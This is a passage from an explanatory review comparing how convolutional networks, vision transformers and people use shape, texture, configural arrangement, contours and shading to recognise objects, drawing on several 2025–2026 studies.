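ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from the weakened texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. CLIP was closest to people.

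But the comparison between shape and texture is unequal. On the team's measures, where an unaltered photograph scores 1, the finer shuffle reduced shape information to 0.18, while almost the same smoothing filter reduced texture only to 0.52. Removing most of the shape but only about half of the texture would make a network seem to depend more on shape even if it used both equally. The team acknowledges that shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could themselves cause errors.

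People lost almost no accuracy when the photographs were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, so they do not need the overall arrangement to name an object in a clear photograph. Tests of configural shape therefore need pictures in which the local parts are not enough to identify the object.

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on medical and aerial images. The medical networks usually relied more on colour, and the aerial ones more on texture, which makes sense for categories such as fields and housing. The same architecture therefore learns to rely on different cues when it is trained on different images.

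Kim's team took another approach and tested each cue alone. They chose ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, and made 6,000 pictures that show only the one cue. They then looked up the position r of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels:

sensitivity = average of 1/r

A correct label scores 1 if the network ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. The measure scores shape and texture separately, so a network that recognises neither gets two low scores. When the team converted these scores into a preference, an ordinary ResNet-50 was almost balanced, with 0.49 for texture. On the cue-conflict images, its preference for texture was 0.77.

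Some of this balance comes from the choice of categories, since the team picked shapes and textures that networks could recognise. The new test also does not show which cue a network would follow if the two cues disagreed. It is better for checking whether a training method improves a network's use of a cue. On the cue-conflict images, adversarial training seemed to strengthen the preference for shape considerably. In Kim's test, it did not significantly change the preference or make networks more sensitive to either cue.

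### Architecture or training

Kayyam defends the claim that networks are biased towards texture, and attributes the bias to the architecture of convolutional networks. He trained small networks to tell squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Either cue alone was enough to classify every training image correctly. When he swapped the textures, the networks classified the objects by texture instead of shape. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The texture covered only the object, so the objection about backgrounds does not apply.

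The experiment shows that a network can depend more on texture than on shape even when both are equally reliable, but it is weak evidence that convolution is the cause. Kayyam also tested a vision transformer and a fully connected network, which has no convolution or any other built-in preference for nearby pixels. Both were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. The reason may be that stripes and dots are easier to tell apart than small squares and circles.

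Letting only the most active units in a convolutional network pass on their signals made the network rely more on shape. Kayyam presents this as proof that a design change can reduce the bias toward texture, but the improvement did not carry over to textured versions of MNIST digits or of small pictures of clothing.

The three teams disagree partly because they ask different questions.

| Study | What it measures | Result for convolutional networks | Main cause |
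|---|---|---|---|
| Burgert and colleagues | Loss of accuracy when one cue is weakened | They depend mainly on local shape | Training and the type of image, with architecture not yet ruled out |
| Kim and colleagues | Recognition of each cue alone | ResNet-50 uses both about equally | Training and architecture both have an effect |
| Kayyam | Which cue wins in a conflict | Texture wins | Architecture |

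Kayyam and Burgert's team disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In the abstract of *Position* (2026), Kayyam argues that apparent evidence for shape bias usually comes from local fragments, not from the relations between an object's parts. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks rely on local shape. They count this as evidence against a texture bias, while Kayyam does not regard it as true shape perception.

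They disagree more about the remedy. Kayyam argues that more data and augmentation only change how a network behaves on familiar images, and that networks need new architectures, perhaps with feedback or explicit representations of parts, to understand overall shape. In Burgert's results, modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the finer shuffle, from 28% to 62%, without changing its architecture. This does not settle the matter, because shuffling removes configural shape, and a network that copes better with shuffling may only have become better at using the separate pieces.

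### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that depends on configural shape and keeps the local parts the same. In a visual anagram, 16 square pieces form a picture of one animal, and the same pieces in another arrangement form a different one, for example a wolf and an elephant. The team made them with an image generator that gradually removes noise from a picture:

1. Start with random noise, and choose two animals and a way of rearranging the 16 squares.
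2. Have the generator estimate what to remove from the picture to make it look more like a wolf.
3. Rearrange the squares and have it estimate what to remove to make the result look more like an elephant.
4. Move the second estimate back to the original arrangement, add it to the first, remove some of the noise and repeat.

The test has 72 pairs of pictures from nine categories. A network's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which it names both pictures correctly. Random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A network that used only the contents of the pieces would score 0, because it would give both pictures in a pair the same label. Unlike in the cue-conflict test, a network cannot raise its score by becoming worse at recognising texture.

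| Network | Training | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16), an image-text model | Images with descriptions | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 networks scored nearly as high as people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. The highest-scoring networks, like DINOv2 and SigLIP, were transformers trained on unlabelled images or on images paired with text.

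The two ViT-B/16 networks have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% for the version trained on labelled images and 75.0% for SigLIP), but SigLIP's configural shape score is more than three times as high. Training can therefore make a large difference to this score even when the basic architecture is the same. The comparison does not show which part of the training was responsible, because SigLIP was trained on a different task and on far more images.

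Training on stylised images, adversarial training and keeping only the most active units all raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural shape score. In Kim's test, however, training methods that promote shape, including training on stylised images, strengthened the preference for shape. The two results are compatible if these methods mainly improve the use of local contour, because Kim's definition of shape includes local structure, while the configural shape score depends on how parts are arranged.

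A network might still solve the anagrams without using the whole arrangement. Moving the pieces changes what lies on either side of each join, so a network could rely on the contours there. BagNets scored close to chance even though their patches can span the joins, but those patches are at most 33 pixels wide, about half the width of a piece. The better networks could be using larger features that cover two or three neighbouring pieces, such as a whole head, but not the entire animal.

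### Removing long-range attention

DINOv2 divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, which exchange information through self-attention. To find out how it solves the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted this exchange at selected layers. They let each patch use information only from patches up to one or two steps away, or only from patches further away. They did not change the separate token that collects information for the final answer.

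DINOv2's configural shape score fell sharply when patches in the middle layers could use information only from their neighbours, but hardly changed when they could use it only from distant patches. The same restrictions had much less effect in early and late layers. DINOv2 therefore seems to analyse patches fairly locally at first, relate distant ones in the middle layers, and then collect the results.

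The two restrictions remove very different amounts of information. A patch in the middle of the grid can reach 13 patches, including itself, within two steps, each horizontal or vertical. Limiting it to these cuts off the other 243, whereas the opposite restriction cuts off only the 13. Losing so much information could damage any network, but general damage is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the ordinary vision transformer, which had a low score to begin with, was less affected by the loss of long-range attention.

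The team also compared internal representations, a method that also works on networks without attention. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another image-text model with a score of 77.8%, two pictures made of the same pieces had similar representations even if they showed different animals. From about the middle of the network, the representations of pictures of the same animal became more alike, and by the last layers, sharing pieces no longer affected how similar two pictures' representations were. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces continued to have the most similar representations through the last layer.

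Networks with higher configural shape scores also tended to be more robust to noise and to rely less on the background. These scores predicted both abilities better than shape bias did, with correlations of 0.81 compared with 0.62 for robustness to noise, and 0.76 compared with 0.32 for lower reliance on the background. The correlations cannot show that configural shape processing causes these abilities, because the networks differ in many other ways. For example, larger and more varied training sets could improve all of these scores.

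### Contours without feedback

The transformers with high anagram scores have no feedback connections, so a network can use the arrangement of parts without feedback. Kayyam's narrower claim covers only feedforward convolutional networks. The best counterexample to it comes from contour integration, the linking of separate fragments into one continuous line.

Neuroscientists have traditionally attributed contour integration to sideways connections between neurons in V1. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez tested whether AlexNet, which has none, could do it. John (2025), in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, reports that the network failed at first but succeeded after further training on contours. Training worked best with gentle curves of about 20 degrees, which are the most common in natural images and the easiest for people to detect. Only networks trained on these curves could also follow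 contours with other curvatures.

AlexNet's receptive fields grow from layer to layer, and this growth turned out to be important. "Pinhole" versions of the network, with small receptive fields in all the convolutional layers, did much worse, even with added layers at the top that covered the whole image. Fragments seem to need linking in stages, first with close neighbours and then over longer distances.

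A feedforward convolutional network can therefore integrate contours, but AlexNet needed special training to do so, beyond ordinary training on ImageNet. A contour is also much simpler than the arrangement of a wolf's head, legs and tail. In a 2018 study described in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025), however, standard convolutional networks struggled to link line segments, while a network with sideways connections learned the task. In a later study, ResNet-50 learned to tell open contours from closed ones but performed very badly on new variations. Feedback or sideways connections may therefore make contour integration easier to learn, even if they are not essential.

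### Broken outlines and five billion images

Lonnqvist's team tested contour integration on everyday objects. They replaced the outlines of 48 objects from 12 categories with separate marks, and varied the number of marks from 12% to 100% of the maximum that fit without overlapping. The marks were either short lines that followed the contour or dots, which have no direction. Of the 50 participants, half saw the lines and half saw the dots, and each picture appeared for a fifth of a second.

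The team compared them with 1,038 networks. Some networks named the objects directly. For others, the team trained a linear classifier on the network's activations, using 120 other fragmented pictures. The table gives approximate average accuracies, calculated from the curves the team fitted to the results of people and of the existing networks they tested. Guessing would give about 8%.

| Marks shown | People | Networks, answering directly | Networks with an added classifier |
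|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

People improved rapidly as the outlines became more complete, while most networks improved little. Most networks did about as well as people on unbroken outlines, so they failed mainly because of the gaps.

Some networks did much better than the average. The size of the training set was the best predictor of success, with a correlation of 0.81, and architecture mattered much less. Networks began to approach human accuracy only after training on about 5 billion images, and even then with the help of the added classifier. Without additional training, OpenAI's GPT-4o was almost as accurate as people.

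People did better with lines than with dots, because lines show where the contour goes next. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference the integration bias. A network that identifies 60% of the line pictures and 50% of the dot pictures has an integration bias of 10 percentage points. Networks trained on more images usually had a larger bias, and among 50 networks, those with a larger bias tended to be more accurate on the distorted photographs of ImageNet-C (a correlation of 0.67).

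To test cause and effect, the team trained small versions of ResNet on both ordinary and fragmented photographs. This improved recognition of fragmented objects and produced a stronger shape bias than training on stylised images did. It also made the networks slightly worse at recognising full-colour pictures.

Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that visual systems may learn contour integration from large amounts of data rather than having it built in. The results are good evidence that networks can learn it this way, but weaker evidence that people do. Five billion images is about twenty times the number of glances a child makes by the age of five, by the rough count earlier. People must therefore start with more useful structure, learn from better examples, or both.

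*Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) supports the case for better training examples. Its general-purpose learning systems developed shape perception from the visual experience of human adults and newborn chicks. Varied views linked in time, like those a person sees when walking around an object, were important, and photographs from the web rarely provide them. Lonnqvist and colleagues note that photographers avoid partly hidden objects, which are common in everyday vision and would give a network practice at joining interrupted contours.

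### Shading and unusual viewpoints

Most tests of shape use flat silhouettes, but shading also shows an object's form. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Mikayla Cutler, Nicholas Baker and colleagues used 100 computer models of objects, such as elephants, mugs and telephones. They rendered each model with 100 textures and from 12 directions, producing 120,000 images with shading and 120,000 without.

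The five networks were three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and Swin. None was an image-text model.

| Observer | Shape named correctly, outline only | Shape named correctly, with shading |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 92% |
| Average of five networks | 35% | 46% |

Even without shading, every network except Swin gave more shape answers than texture answers. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56%, compared with 22% on the original cue-conflict images. These images followed the design Kayyam prefers, with texture only on the object and a black background, so his finding that networks give more texture answers does not hold for all images of this kind. The networks were still not good at recognising shapes. Even if every texture answer had counted as correct, their average accuracy would have been about 62%, well below people's.

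Cutler and colleagues then compared typical views, in which an object faces the viewer or appears in profile, with unusual ones, such as an elephant from behind. Shading raised people's accuracy on unusual views from 85% to 94% but made no significant difference on typical views. With shading, the networks gained 12 percentage points on typical views and only 8 on unusual ones. The team concludes that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks treat it as another surface pattern.

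This is plausible, but people named 95% of objects correctly in typical views without shading, which left little room for improvement. The networks had much more room. Only harder pictures of typical views could show whether people really benefit less from shading there.

The team also trained ViT further on the shaded pictures, with shape as the correct answer. When they adjusted only the last set of weights, its accuracy on shaded pictures rose from 62% to about 98%. ViT must therefore already have had features that could identify these shapes, but relied on them too little. When the team adjusted all its weights using only typical views, it also recognised 97% of unusual views from the outline alone. But the training and test pictures showed the same 100 objects, so it may have learned those particular outlines rather than a general way of recognising shapes.

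### Plain silhouettes and crosses

Biyu He and colleagues published the study with the cross-filled outlines in *iScience* in September 2026. According to Deutschlandfunk, they compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 altered pictures. Some were solid black silhouettes, some showed fur or another surface without an outline, and some showed many small copies of an object in rows, which preserved the internal details but removed the overall shape.

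No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people whenever recognition depended on overall shape alone, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color also reports. A follow-up experiment used crosses.

These results seem to conflict with the near-human scores of the best networks on visual anagrams and fragmented objects. The difference may come partly from which networks were tested. Deutschlandfunk describes them as very varied in design and training but does not name them, so it is unclear whether they included image-text models like SigLIP. The pictures also differ, since a visual anagram still contains painted details that can look like an eye or an ear in the right arrangement, while a black silhouette has only its outline.

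The crosses also make the task harder because a network has to ignore a conspicuous pattern as well as recognise the outline. A network that could name the empty outline might still label the filled one "chain mail". But the networks also did worse than people on plain silhouettes, which contain no such pattern, so the crosses cannot fully explain the gap.
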